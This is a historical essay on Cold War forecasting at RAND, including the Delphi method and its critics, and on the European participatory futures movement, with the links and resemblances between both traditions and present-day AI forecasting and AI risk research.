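# How Cold War Forecasting and the Participatory Futures Movement Shaped AI Risk Thinking

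## Two rival ways of studying the future

The systematic study of the future took shape after 1945 in two groups that did not much trust each other. The first worked at or around the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in Santa Monica, California, funded largely by the US military. They wanted to help governments plan by forecasting, which means estimating how likely future events are or when they will happen. The second group, mostly European scholars, journalists and peace activists, wanted people to imagine several possible futures, argue about which was desirable, and act on the answer. By the end of the 1960s they were calling this futures studies.

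Some researchers now forecast the development of artificial intelligence (AI), and others study whether it could cause a catastrophe. Many of their methods resemble RAND's, including expert surveys, written scenarios, crisis games and computer models. A smaller number of projects share the second group's concern and ask members of the public what they want from AI. Some of these similarities were inherited directly from the earlier groups. Others may not have been, and telling which requires evidence about particular people and documents.

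### RAND and a war without precedents

RAND was created because General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who commanded the US Army Air Forces, and Franklin Collbohm, an executive at the Douglas Aircraft Company, feared in September 1945 that demobilisation would scatter the scientists the government had assembled for the war. On 1 October the Air Forces gave Douglas a special contract for Project RAND (short for "research and development") to study the long-range planning of future weapons. By May 1946 the project had produced a design study for an artificial satellite. Douglas executives then worried that the arrangement would look like a conflict of interest when they bid for hardware contracts. On 14 May 1948 RAND became an independent nonprofit corporation, and in November it took over the contract with what was by then the US Air Force.

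Nuclear war soon became a central subject. During the Second World War, mathematicians had improved anti-submarine patrols and bombing raids by studying the records of earlier ones, a practice called operations research. A planner in 1950 had no such records for nuclear war. The United States had dropped two atomic bombs on a country that could not reply in kind, and nobody had ever fought a war in which both sides held the weapon. The historian Jenny Andersson's *The Future of the World* (2018) describes how RAND's staff used games and simulations to supply imagined experience in place of the facts they could not observe. Her *Governing the Future* (2014) traces two other techniques to the same effort to model military decisions: Delphi, a procedure for questioning experts anonymously in rounds, and the scenario, a described sequence of events leading to a possible future.

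By the 1960s some of RAND's staff thought that methods that worked for missiles would also work for society. Olaf Helmer, a mathematician and one of the inventors of Delphi, was the most confident. *The Great Future Debate and the Struggle for the World* (Andersson, 2012) quotes his hope for a theory that would let people handle social and political problems "as confidently as we do with problems in physics and chemistry". Civilian agencies were already borrowing program budgeting from Robert McNamara's Defense Department, and forecasting also spread from defense to civilian work. In 1964 the American Academy of Arts and Sciences asked the sociologist Daniel Bell to lead the Commission on the Year 2000, a group that would study the next decades of American society. Its members included the anthropologist Margaret Mead and Herman Kahn, the RAND strategist notorious for his books on nuclear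 war.

The transfer did not always go well. In the 1970s New York City used RAND's computer models to decide which fire stations to close, and most of the closed stations were in relatively poor areas such as the South Bronx. Even when a model predicts response times well, the people affected by the decision can be left without a say in it. RAND's European critics had been making roughly this complaint.

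Helmer left RAND to work on civilian questions full time. In 1968 he, Theodore Gordon, Paul Baran, Arnold Kramish and Frank Davidson set up the Institute for the Future in Middletown, Connecticut, as a spin-off. It moved its headquarters to California in 1970 and still operates there. Andersson calls it a "civilian RAND". Its 1966 prospectus set three tasks, the second of which was not forecasting: to explore the possible futures of the United States and the world, to find out which seemed desirable and why, and to look for ways of making those more probable.

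### The European futurists

Ossip Flechtheim, a Ukrainian-born Jewish Marxist and political scientist, coined the word "futurology" in the 1940s while in exile in the United States. He envisioned a scientific discipline that included utopian thinking, so that a futurologist would ask what was desirable as well as what was likely. He considered forecasting alone deeply conservative, because forecasters projected the destructive trends of the present forward and had no means of questioning them. In *A Movement Matured*, Daye (2023) credits H. G. Wells and Flechtheim with calling for the discipline, and North American researchers such as Helmer and Kahn with supplying its first real methods.

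Fred Polak, who had helped build the Dutch planning system after the war, argued in a 1955 book that images of the future pull a society towards them, and that people alone are responsible for where they end up. He thought the West had run out of hopeful images for the first time in three thousand years and had left advertisers, politicians and warmongers to supply new ones. Robert Jungk, a journalist, became famous for a history of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. In an earlier book about the United States, he had treated RAND's giant computer as the symbol of a civilisation that had surrendered its decisions to machines. He also devised the future workshop, in which groups of citizens work out the future they want. Flechtheim, Polak and Jungk had all experienced Nazism first-hand, as refugees or resisters, and Andersson traces their preoccupation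 with technology in the service of total power to that experience. Johan Galtung, the Norwegian founder of peace research, was a generation younger and thought the future offered a third way between the two superpowers.

Bertrand de Jouvenel fits less well into this group. He was a French political writer who had moved in fascist circles in the 1930s, interviewed Hitler in 1936, and re-emerged in the 1950s as a pro-American liberal. With a Ford Foundation grant he started Futuribles, a project named by combining the French words for "possible futures". His book *The Art of Conjecture* became almost a bible for futures studies. It argues that reliable facts exist only about the past, so looking ahead is an art. But de Jouvenel was not a participatory democrat. Farsight's *Futures By Democracy or Design?*, which draws on Andersson's book, portrays him as a conservative who feared the impulses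 of mass politics and looked to expert conjecture to contain them. Time's *The Futurists*, however, credits him with proposing that television portray several futures and let the public vote for the one it preferred.

Mankind 2000, the organisation that brought these people together, grew out of the campaign against nuclear weapons. Jungk proposed it in 1964, at the first congress of the International Confederation for Disarmament and Peace, and a committee formed under that name in London in November 1965. James Wellesley-Wesley, its first executive director, did much of the organising. Mankind 2000, Galtung's peace research institute in Oslo and an institute Jungk had founded in Vienna together convened the first international conference on futures research, near Oslo.

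The conference took place in 1967, although some sources say 1968. The Polish sociologist Jan Strzelecki published an account of it within about a year, in *Mankind, A.D. 2000* (1968), and dated it to 12–15 September 1967. The organisers' own history at Mankind 2000 also gives September 1967. The sources with the later date are Andersson's 2012 article and *Origins of the World Futures Studies Federation* (2005), a memoir by Masini, an Italian sociologist who later led the movement.

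Strzelecki's account is also the best evidence of who was there and what they wanted. Of the 60 participants, 15 were Americans, the largest national group, and only 6 came from socialist countries. He identified a "technocratic" tendency, led by Americans, whose members studied future inventions and their social effects. Others, whom he called ideologists and humanists, wanted to democratise how the future was chosen and shaped. He reported that most people in both groups cared less about what was going to happen than about what they could do about it. Participants disagreed, however, about the professional "futurologist". Many firmly opposed the idea that anyone could be an expert on the future as such.

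A second conference was held in Kyoto in April 1970 and a third in Bucharest in September 1972, where the participants voted to found a permanent body, the World Futures Studies Federation. In *The First Fifteen Years*, the Dutch sociologist Bart van Steenbergen (2005) recalls a single vote against, cast by a fellow Dutchman, Michel van Hulten, after an impassioned speech. Neither man could later remember the speech's arguments. The plural "Futures" was more contentious. The Romanian hosts held that the laws of history and the will of the Party allowed only one future, and according to two later presidents of the Federation, a party representative at the front of the room stood up to object.

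The founders ratified the Federation's charter in Paris in 1973. Masini, who was present, remembers this happening in June, but the World Futures Studies Federation gives the date as 26 May. De Jouvenel became the first president, and Galtung succeeded him in 1974. The movement accused RAND of planning everyone's future from California, but it did its own planning mainly from Western Europe and North America. The Federation's statutes promised to promote futures studies and critical thinking "among all people", but in 1980 its members were 152 Europeans, 71 North Americans, 30 Africans and 30 Asians. UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, twice refused the Federation a closer status because it did not sufficiently represent the world.

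### Something to predict or something to choose

The quarrel between the two groups usually comes down to this: is the future something to predict, or something to choose?

There is a good case for prediction, because a government deciding whether to build a missile or a hospital has to compare future consequences. If its officials refuse to forecast, they will still act on some expectation, only a vaguer one that nobody can check afterwards. The case for choice starts from de Jouvenel's remark in *Political Science and Prevision* that "the future alone is sensitive to our actions". People can know facts about the past because it is fixed, but the future depends partly on what people decide, including the people who read the forecast. A forecaster who treats the future as one more fact leaves their decisions out.

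The critics also made the political objection that whoever pays for a forecast tends to set its questions. According to the volume of papers that Jungk and Galtung edited from the Oslo conference, government departments, armed forces and large companies had ordered and financed at least four fifths of futures work. Delphi became a symbol of this problem. Andersson observes that RAND's experts could estimate the probability of a nuclear war, but the method never required them to consider whether such a war was desirable.

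In principle the standard formula for a rational decision has room for both sides. The expected value of an action *a* is a sum over its possible outcomes *o*:

EV(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × V(*o*)

Here P is the probability of an outcome if one takes the action, and V is how good or bad that outcome would be. RAND's forecasters worked on estimating P. Their critics asked who had chosen V and who had drawn up the list of actions. If Polak is right that people's images of the future help to bring it about, then what people value changes what is probable, so experts cannot estimate P separately from the public's choice of V.

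Polak made a related point against de Jouvenel at Oslo. De Jouvenel had proposed "look-out" institutions, in which experts would lay out possible futures for others to consider. By Strzelecki's account, Polak replied that scholars would then write the plays while politicians alone decided which to stage. Scientists were already helping to carry out goals they had not set, and he wanted them to help set those goals. Polak was arguing for social scientists to have more power, and he said little here about ordinary citizens, who were Jungk's main concern.

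The slogans also misdescribe RAND's people. In 1967 Helmer wrote of "a multitude of possible futures", whose probabilities planners could estimate and to some extent manipulate. Seefried's *Shaping Tomorrow's World*, a history of the field centred on West Germany, opens with this passage. Helmer also insisted repeatedly that the purpose of Delphi was to improve decisions, not to predict the actual future. He counted a gloomy forecast as a success if it frightened people into preventing the event. Bell told *Time* that prediction should "widen the spheres of moral choice". His commission's proceedings, published as *Daedalus*' *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), included working sessions on the limitations of forecasting and on "The Need for Normative Statements".

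Jungk, on the other side, wanted to keep RAND's tools. Introducing the Oslo conference, he asked whether forecasting, scenario writing and systems analysis (comparing whole policies or weapon systems by their modelled cost and effect) could serve civilian purposes, and he objected to leaving them with a "technocratic elite". Van Steenbergen recalls that participants in Kyoto three years later were still debating whether to emphasise prediction or visions of a desirable future, whether to admit everybody or only professionals, and whether to advise policymakers or address the public.

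The groups disagreed mainly about who should choose and whether the goals themselves were open to discussion. Dividing the early futurists into two groups is also a simplification. Seefried sorts them into three styles of thought: empirical (Helmer and Kahn), critical and emancipatory (Jungk and Flechtheim), and normative (de Jouvenel). Her scheme fits de Jouvenel better, since he shared the Europeans' doubts about a science of the future and the Americans' faith in experts.

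De Jouvenel was also the main link between the two approaches. Bell put him in touch with RAND's forecasters, and in January 1965 RAND published his seventeen-page paper *Futuribles* (de Jouvenel, 1965). In it he wrote that there could be no science of the future, though there were rigorous ways of thinking about it. Helmer and his colleagues had started looking for a general theory of prediction a few years earlier.

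Andersson's 2012 article also describes a conference on prediction at Yale Law School, where de Jouvenel criticised game theory in front of Helmer, Gordon and several leading game theorists. She dates the conference to 1964 in her text but to December 1965 in her footnote, and she lists among those present the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in 1957. She also places Jungk in the audience and says he wrote home about American forecasters as cowboys, but the newspaper article she cites for this appeared in May 1965 and its headline refers to a meeting in Paris. Jungk's presence at Yale is much less certain than de Jouvenel's contact with RAND, which the 1965 paper proves independently.

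No one from the RAND group joined the Federation, but some Federation members were close to military and strategic thinking, among them Zbigniew Brzezinski, later US national security adviser. Harold Linstone, who attended the Bucharest conference, went on to co-edit the standard handbook on Delphi. In 1970, Americans connected with the Institute for the Future took editorial control of *Futures*, one of the field's main journals.

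### Where thinking about AI risk comes from

AI forecasting today is spread across several organisations. The research group Epoch AI tracks computing power and test results. METR, an independent evaluator, measures how long a task AI systems can complete on their own. Volunteers on the website Metaculus post probabilities for future events, and the AI Futures Project writes detailed scenarios. Researchers study AI risk in universities, in nonprofits such as the Center for AI Safety and RAND, in public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and in the companies that build the most capable systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many of them are concerned with existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

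AI risk researchers have no records of machines overtaking people in most intellectual work, just as RAND had no records of earlier nuclear wars. This alone would lead a sensible person to use expert opinion, scenarios and models, even without knowing of Olaf Helmer. Similar methods are therefore fairly weak evidence that AI risk research descends from RAND's work.

Several central ideas about AI risk came from elsewhere. In 1965 I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing during the war, published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence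 explosion". People would not need to invent anything further, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Each improvement might not make the next one easy enough for the process to run away. Good argued from a definition, without a panel of experts or a computer model, and his proviso about control anticipates much of what AI safety researchers now work on.

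Another source is transhumanism, the movement that hopes to overcome human biological limits, such as ageing, through technology. The biologist Julian Huxley promoted the word in 1957. By the 1990s transhumanists were discussing superhuman AI on internet mailing lists, at first with more hope than fear. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom and the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the people who did most to establish AI risk as a subject, took part in those discussions. In 2002 Bostrom published a paper that separated existential risks from lesser disasters, because humanity could not recover from an existential disaster and learn by trial and error. It listed both a badly programmed superintelligence and nuclear war among the possible causes. The Cold War therefore had a place in his thinking, but the framework came from moral philosophy and transhumanist debate. He founded the Future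 of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and published *Superintelligence* in 2014.

Because AI risk thinking has so many possible sources, a claim that its researchers took something from RAND or the European futurists needs a documented link. Such a link can be a shared person, institution, grant, citation or stated debt. De Jouvenel's 1965 paper has a documented link to RAND, since RAND's name is on the cover. A likeness is a similarity between old and new practice for which nobody has shown such a link. If the organisers of a citizens' panel on AI ask people first to criticise the present and then to imagine alternatives, their method closely resembles Jungk's. It is still only a likeness unless they cite him, learned the procedure from someone who got it from him, or have some other documented link to him.

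The test can count trivial links and miss real ones. A researcher who cites Helmer in a footnote may have taken nothing from him, while one who follows his instructions for running a panel has taken a good deal. A likeness may also reflect a real link whose evidence is lost or inaccessible. When Andersson wrote her 2012 article, Daniel Bell's papers at Harvard were unavailable, his records at the American Academy were closed to researchers indefinitely, and most of Mankind 2000's archive had disappeared.

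## How RAND turned expert opinion into forecasts

A planner who has neither a theory nor past records can still ask experts. From the late 1940s, RAND's staff looked for better ways to do this than calling a meeting. The method that lasted was Delphi, named after the Greek oracle, which questioned experts anonymously in rounds. In *Analysis of the Future*, Helmer (1967) wrote that planners were replacing "haphazard intuitive gambles" with "sober and craftsmanlike analysis". Whether Delphi deserved that description depends on how far it brought experts into agreement and how often the answer they agreed on was right, which are easy to confuse.

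### Expert judgment as evidence

Helmer and the philosopher Nicholas Rescher set out a theoretical defence of using expert judgment in a 1959 paper, "On the Epistemology of the Inexact Sciences". They argued that economists and military planners do not have general laws like those of physics and should not wait for them. An experienced person knows many particular facts and many regularities that have exceptions, and can often judge how these bear on a new case without being able to write the reasoning down. If the person's earlier predictions have usually been right, the new judgment is evidence, much as a reading from a reliable instrument is evidence even for someone who cannot explain how the instrument works.

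Experts' track records were a weak basis for trusting their forecasts about nuclear war. Nobody could test an expert on nuclear war against earlier nuclear wars, the way an engineer can test a thermometer against boiling water. Being right about next year's steel output does not show that an economist can predict the effects of bombing steelworks.

Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, made the more practical argument that intuition already guided government plans for schools and weapons ten to fifty years ahead, so planners might as well collect it systematically from people who knew the field. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, added that analysts tended to dismiss anything short of knowledge as speculation. He placed opinion between the two, defining it as belief with some evidence behind it but not enough to count as knowledge. He also warned that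 any given opinion has a reasonable chance of being false.

### How a Delphi works

Norman Dalkey, a RAND mathematician who developed Delphi with Helmer, thought committees were a poor way to combine opinions. *Delphi* (Dalkey, 1967) cites psychological studies in which the member who talked most swayed the group, although how much members talked did not correlate significantly with how well they knew the subject. Members also felt pressure to compromise, and much of the discussion was irrelevant to the problem. A typical Delphi tries to avoid these problems as follows.

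1. The organisers choose a panel of people who know the subject and send each of them a questionnaire. It usually asks for numbers, such as the year by which an invention has an even chance of existing.
2. The panellists answer privately. They do not learn who gave which answer.
3. The organisers put the answers in order and find the median, which has half the answers on each side, and the interquartile range, which contains the middle half. They send both to the panel and invite everyone to reconsider.
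4. They ask anyone whose answer lies well outside the range to give reasons.
5. They circulate these reasons without names, collect counter-arguments and ask for new estimates. After the last round, the median serves as the group's answer and the range shows how much disagreement is left.

Gordon and Helmer asked a panel when reliable weather forecasts would arrive. The median answer was 1975, and the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the answers, was 1972 to 1988. A single answer of "never" would make an average meaningless but would hardly move the median.

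The organisers have a good deal of power because they pick the panel, write the questions, decide which disagreements to pursue and summarise the panellists' reasons. Anonymity reduces the panellists' influence on each other but leaves this power intact.

### Seven experts and the atomic bomb

RAND's staff had already practised combining expert opinions on horse racing, where they could check several handicappers' combined tips against the result within a day. In the experiment that became Delphi, which had no such check, Dalkey and Helmer asked seven experts to take the position of a Soviet planner and estimate how many atomic bombs would cut American arms production by a set amount. RAND kept the results secret for about a decade, until *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) described the experiment publicly.

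According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the seven were four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. The article dates RAND's internal report to November 1951, though Dalkey later gave 1953 as the year in which he and Helmer introduced the method. The first estimates ran from 50 bombs to 5,000. By the end they ran from 167 to 360. (The article also prints 367 for the upper figure, which makes little difference.)

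The highest estimate was 100 times the lowest at the start (5,000 bombs versus 50) and about 2.2 times the lowest at the end (360 versus 167). The range narrowed by 96%, from 4,950 bombs to 193.

This is an impressive amount of agreement, but it tells us nothing about whether the experts were right. Suppose the true number had been 1,000. The first range would have contained it and the last would not, so the experts would have converged on a wrong answer. More generally, one can write the estimate of expert *i* as

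*x*ᵢ = *T* + *b* + *e*ᵢ

where *T* is the true number, *b* is an error that all the experts share and *e*ᵢ is an error peculiar to that expert. The difference between two experts is *x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ = *e*ᵢ − *e*ⱼ. Both *T* and *b* have dropped out. Further rounds can shrink the individual errors almost to nothing and leave the shared error exactly where it was, and nobody who looks only at the spread of answers can tell. Seven people who relied on similar intelligence about factories, fires and repairs could easily have had a large error in common. Fortunately, nobody has ever found out the value of *T*.

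The experts' reasons may have been more useful than their numerical estimates. Dalkey recalled that a Delphi study on strategic bombing had revealed the rough model behind the experts' estimates, and that analysts later worked out that model in detail.

### The long-range study of 1964

Delphi became widely known through a 1963–64 study by Theodore Gordon, then a RAND consultant, and Helmer. They set up six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and future weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart. Gordon and Helmer approached roughly 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Of those 82, 42 were RAND staff or consultants. The outsiders included Bertrand de Jouvenel and the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke.

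Gordon and Helmer first asked the science panel to name inventions that were both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. They reduced the replies to 49 items, asked the panellists how probable each was in successive periods, and worked out the year when each panellist thought the chance reached 50%. The median date for one item, the popular use of drugs to control personality, was 2050. When Gordon and Helmer reworded the item to specify non-narcotic drugs that produced particular psychological changes, the median moved to 2000. They then circulated a minority's reasons for expecting a longer wait, which were that research had barely begun and that the public would object. The median still moved earlier, to 1983.

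A forecast that shifts by 67 years in three rounds is not very reliable, even if the panellists' final estimates are close together. Gordon and Helmer guessed that clearer wording had narrowed the range, but they were unsure what had moved the median.

The automation panel's questions about machine intelligence changed even more. The original item was about computing machines becoming the most significant intelligence on earth, and at least a quarter of the panel answered "never". Gordon and Helmer replaced it with a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150. The median forecast was 1995, with an interquartile range of 1985 to 2025. For the final round they explained that "comprehends" meant only that the machine could respond to questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams. The median then moved to 1990, and the range narrowed to 1984 to 2000. Much of the original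 disagreement went away because the panel was now answering an easier question. The results of today's surveys of AI researchers still depend on which definition the surveyors choose.

The same panel expected automatic decision-making to be widely used in management by 1979. Its median forecast for a direct link between brain and computer that would extend human intelligence was 2010, with a range of 1985 to 2600. The science panel's forecast for the link was 2020, with an upper quartile of "never".

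Almost all the automation panellists thought unemployment caused by machines would be a very serious problem, and a third expected social upheaval. They rated ten remedies for effectiveness, desirability and likelihood. New kinds of employment and retraining were rated highly, and laws to protect service jobs from automation were rated lowest. Gordon and Helmer did ask about desirability here, although critics later objected that Delphi left out the question of which future was wanted. However, they put the question to experts they had selected themselves.

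In their summary, Gordon and Helmer give the median probability of "another major war" as 10% within ten years and 25% within 25 years, but later in the report they give the 25-year median as 20%. The war panel lowered its estimates between its first questionnaire, in June 1963, and its last, in January 1964, so the higher figure may come from the first and the lower from the last. The question did not mention nuclear war, so these are not probabilities of nuclear war. If a major war did break out, the panel thought the most likely cause was the escalation of a political crisis (45%), followed by the escalation of a smaller war already under way (37%), inadvertence (11%) and surprise attack (7%).

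The panel also estimated how far its favoured policies would reduce the danger. The median 25-year probability fell by 70%, but when Gordon and Helmer calculated the reduction in each panellist's own estimate, the median reduction was only 33%. The group figures therefore made the typical panellist seem about twice as hopeful as he was.

### How much the panels agreed, and how often they were right

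Opinions usually converge in a Delphi. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, found that a wide initial spread of answers generally shrank with each round. When Gordon and Helmer repeated a question in their 1964 study, the final interquartile range was typically five eighths as wide as the original. Some of this narrowing may have come from changes in who was answering, since between 36% and 53% of the participants, depending on the panel, filled in only one questionnaire.

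Gordon and Helmer also found that experts disagreed more about events they expected to be further away. For an event with a median date *x* years ahead, the interquartile range ran on average from about 2*x*/3 to 5*x*/3 years ahead. For a median date of 2000, then 36 years away, the range would run from 24 to 60 years ahead, or 1988 to 2024. This range covers the middle half of the experts' opinions and does not mean that the event had a 50% chance of happening between those dates.

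The forecasts are now old enough to check. Gordon and Helmer combined the panels' results into short descriptions of the world in 1984 and 2000. The table covers every civilian forecast in the 1984 description except the probability of war, which a single outcome cannot test. It leaves out the military forecasts because many, such as "greatly" improved anti-submarine techniques, are too vague to score. Some of the civilian forecasts are also vague, which makes their verdicts debatable.

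| Forecast for 1984 | Situation in 1984 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| World population of 4.3 billion | About 4.8 billion | Wrong |
| Automation and desalinated sea water help agriculture | Machinery had spread, but desalinated water cost too much for most crops | Partly right |
| Effective fertility control and a falling birth rate | Both, in much of the world | Right |
| Organ transplants and artificial organs are common | Kidney transplants and pacemakers were common, artificial hearts experimental | Partly right |
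| Personality-control drugs are widespread and widely accepted | Doctors prescribed many tranquillisers, but critics had multiplied | Partly right |
| Sophisticated teaching machines are in general use | Few schools had them | Wrong |
| Automated libraries find and reproduce material | Computers found references but seldom supplied whole texts | Partly right |
| A worldwide satellite relay system | In operation | Right |
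| Automatic translating machines aid communication | Only a few specialised systems | Wrong |
| Automation reaches many services and some management decisions | Common in routine work, rare in management | Partly right |
| A permanent base on the Moon | None | Wrong |
| Crewed flights past Mars and Venus | None | Wrong |
| Laboratories in deep space | Crewed laboratories only in Earth orbit | Wrong |
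| Nuclear and ion engines are becoming available | Ion engines had flown, but the US had cancelled its nuclear rocket | Partly right |

Two of the fourteen forecasts were right, six were partly right and six were wrong. Three of the six wrong forecasts concern space, where the panel had agreed most closely about the near future. Gordon and Helmer attributed this agreement to the firm timetable that the space specialists expected to keep. The United States abandoned that timetable when it cut spending on crewed exploration after the Moon landings, so everyone who had relied on it was wrong for the same reason. Here we can see the shared error *b*, which was hidden in the bomb experiment.

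The description of 2000 was no more accurate. It included fusion power, people on Mars, mining on the Moon and control of regional weather, none of which had happened. World population was about 6.1 billion, not the predicted 5.1 billion. The panel was more accurate about genetics. It expected doctors to correct some hereditary defects, and around 2000 gene therapy produced its first clear successes against an inherited immune disorder. Machines that could answer the questions in an ordinary IQ test arrived only in the 2020s, at least two decades after even the upper quartile of the automation panel's estimates.

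In *Should we trust the oracle?*, Kreling asked contributors to a different Delphi, from 1969, to review their predictions. Those forecasts had also been too optimistic, and many of the contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project. Neither check shows that a committee or a single expert would have done better. Showing that would require an experiment that applies different methods to the same questions.

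### Dalkey's experiments with known answers

Dalkey ran such experiments, using questions whose answers he could look up in an almanac but his subjects did not know. He had a simple argument for taking the median of a group. If the true answer is higher than the median, everyone who answered at or below the median is at least as far from the truth as the median is, and these people make up at least half the group. The same reasoning applies if the true answer is lower. So the median is always at least as close to the truth as half of the individual answers. It may still be very far off, because the argument doesn't limit the size of the error.

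He first wanted to know why answers converged. In an experiment that he described in 1967, 23 people answered twenty questions, saw the group's results and answered again. A control group of 11 people answered the questions a second time without seeing any results or being reminded of their own first answers. The two groups converged by similar amounts on all but two questions, and the control group's second answers were just as accurate. Much of the convergence seemed to come from thinking again, but feedback had some influence. The second range of answers fell inside the first on all twenty questions for the group that saw results, and on thirteen for the control group.

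In the summer of 1967, Dalkey compared Delphi with face-to-face discussion. Ten graduate students worked in two groups of five, and each group answered half of the questions by questionnaire and half after a structured discussion. Dalkey expected discussion to win because people could exchange more information. If anything, the questionnaires were slightly more accurate, although the difference was significant on only one measure. The students would have been more accurate if they had taken the median of anonymous initial guesses instead of adopting the consensus they reached by talking. The questionnaire answers were more accurate in the second round than in the fourth. Dalkey thought the students might have been tired, or might have run out of useful information and begun to drift.

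In a larger series in 1968, fourteen groups of students from the University of California, Los Angeles, gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 questions. More often than not, discussion made a group's estimate less accurate, while anonymous feedback made it more accurate. Dalkey also found that the average error was larger when first-round answers were more spread out. Groups that rated themselves more competent on a question tended to answer it more accurately, which suggested that organisers could attach a rough accuracy score to each result.

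These findings are useful, but they come from almanac questions and may not apply to forecasts about the year 2000. Students who guess at a known statistic make different mistakes, many of which cancel out, while experts on a future technology may share mistakes because they have read the same plans and believe in the same budget. Dalkey was careful about what his experiments supported. In 1967 he knew of no case in which anyone had used Delphi explicitly to support a particular policy decision.

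### Sackman's critique

Other organisations adopted Delphi without waiting for the evidence. By 1974 researchers had published hundreds of Delphi studies, and companies and governments in the United States, Britain, Japan and the Soviet Union had taken up the method. The CIA's *A Delphi Examination of Future Soviet Strategic Military Objectives* (1971) is an example from intelligence work.

RAND then published *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), a critique of the method it had invented. Harold Sackman, a RAND researcher, examined about 150 studies and compared Delphi with the standards that psychologists apply to questionnaires and experiments. He concluded that organisations should stop using conventional Delphi until it had been scientifically established.

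He had three main objections. First, organisers rarely defined an expert in a way that another researcher could repeat, and there was considerable evidence that experts and lay people often gave indistinguishable answers. Second, the feedback pushed people towards the middle, so the apparent consensus was really "manipulated group suggestion". Third, organisers combined raw opinions, often snap judgments about vague questions, and presented the total as systematic prediction, with undeserved authority because the respondents were called experts.

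Gordon and Helmer had anticipated several of these points. In 1964 they conceded that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous, that no panellist was equally competent across a broad field, and that they should have pressed harder for the reasons behind minority opinions. But they argued that committees have the same faults, usually in a worse form, and that decision-makers who gave up Delphi would go on consulting committees. In 1975 Peter Goldschmidt argued that Sackman had blamed the method for the faults of badly run studies. A later paper, *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, proposed judging a forecast by how well it separates genuine uncertainty from avoidable uncertainty, rather than by how uncertain it is.

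The two sides were partly comparing Delphi with different things. Its defenders compared it with meetings, and Dalkey's experiments give them some support. Sackman compared it with carefully designed questionnaires, a comparison the experiments do not address. The results from Dalkey's control group are a problem for both sides. Its members converged without any feedback, so conformity cannot explain all the agreement in a Delphi. But they were also just as accurate without it, which makes it less clear what feedback, the most distinctive part of the procedure, adds. The later finding that answers improved between rounds does not settle this, since people may improve simply by thinking again.

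Sackman's recommendation went further than his evidence. He admitted that he had not surveyed every application of Delphi, so he had suggested but not proved that most of its results were unreliable. His objection to presenting opinion as prediction is much harder to answer. The median date of 1990 for machine intelligence summarises the opinions of a dozen or so people in 1964, and organisers ought to report it that way.

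### When one event changes the chance of another

Another limitation of Delphi, which better questionnaires would not remove, is that panellists usually estimate each event separately, although events affect each other. Gordon and Helmer noticed this when a minority of the population panel predicted famine while the science panel was forecasting synthetic food. In the later 1960s they developed cross-impact analysis, in which experts also estimate how one event would change the probability of another.

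Fusion power and cheap desalination were both on the science panel's list. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a panel gives fusion a probability of 0.3 and desalination 0.5. The panel also says that the probability of desalination would rise to 0.8 if fusion came first, because fusion would supply cheap energy. Assume desalination has no effect on fusion.

In the early versions of the method, a computer picked the events in random order, decided at random whether each one happened, and adjusted the probabilities of those still to come. In half of the runs it would settle fusion first, and the probability of desalination would be

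0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.59

In the other half of the runs, it would decide desalination first, using the original probability of 0.5. The average over many runs is about 0.545, so the interaction raises the forecast by about 4.5 percentage points.

That result may count fusion twice. If the experts already had fusion in mind when they said 0.5, then 0.5 is the overall probability and should not change. What changes is the probability of desalination *without* fusion, *q*. Treating 0.8 as the probability of desalination given fusion,

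0.5 = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × *q*

which makes *q* about 0.37. The same three numbers therefore lead to different forecasts, depending on what the experts meant by the first estimate. An organiser has to ask them.

The calculation can also reveal contradictions. If the panel had given fusion a probability of 0.7, the probability of both events would be 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. But both events can't be more likely than desalination alone, which the panel put at 0.5, so at least one of the estimates must change. Dalkey worked out general conditions that such estimates must meet in a chapter of Linstone and Turoff's *The Delphi Method* (1975), the standard handbook.

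The technique is probably best used for checking consistency, because the number of judgments soon becomes unmanageable. With *n* events, the experts must consider *n*(*n* − 1) effects of one event on another. The science panel's 49 items would require 2,352 judgments, without counting how two events together might affect a third.

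## Surveys, tournaments and markets for AI forecasts

AI researchers took up Delphi, RAND's forecasting method, before RAND published Sackman's attack on it. In *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (1973), Firschein, Fischler and colleagues at Lockheed and the Stanford Research Institute reported what they called a Delphi study. They gave experts in the field a list of products that AI research might lead to. The experts estimated when each product would exist as a prototype and when it would be on sale. They also judged whether the products' uses and social effects were possible and whether they were desirable.

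Most later surveys look more like a simpler poll that Firschein and colleagues reprinted in the same paper. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists when machines would match adult human intelligence. Of those, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said longer (Muehlhauser 2016, *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*). Muehlhauser knew of no other expert survey on the question from before 2005. People have confused the poll with the Delphi. According to AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism*, a later collection of AI predictions seems to have counted Michie's results twice, the second time under Firschein's name.

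Delphi remained in use. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues invited 32 experts to a Delphi, citing Helmer for the technique. Fifteen took part, and twelve stayed to rate the results. The researchers asked the experts how to forecast AI rather than when it would arrive, and one of their highest priorities was checking earlier forecasts.

### Thousands of researchers, one round

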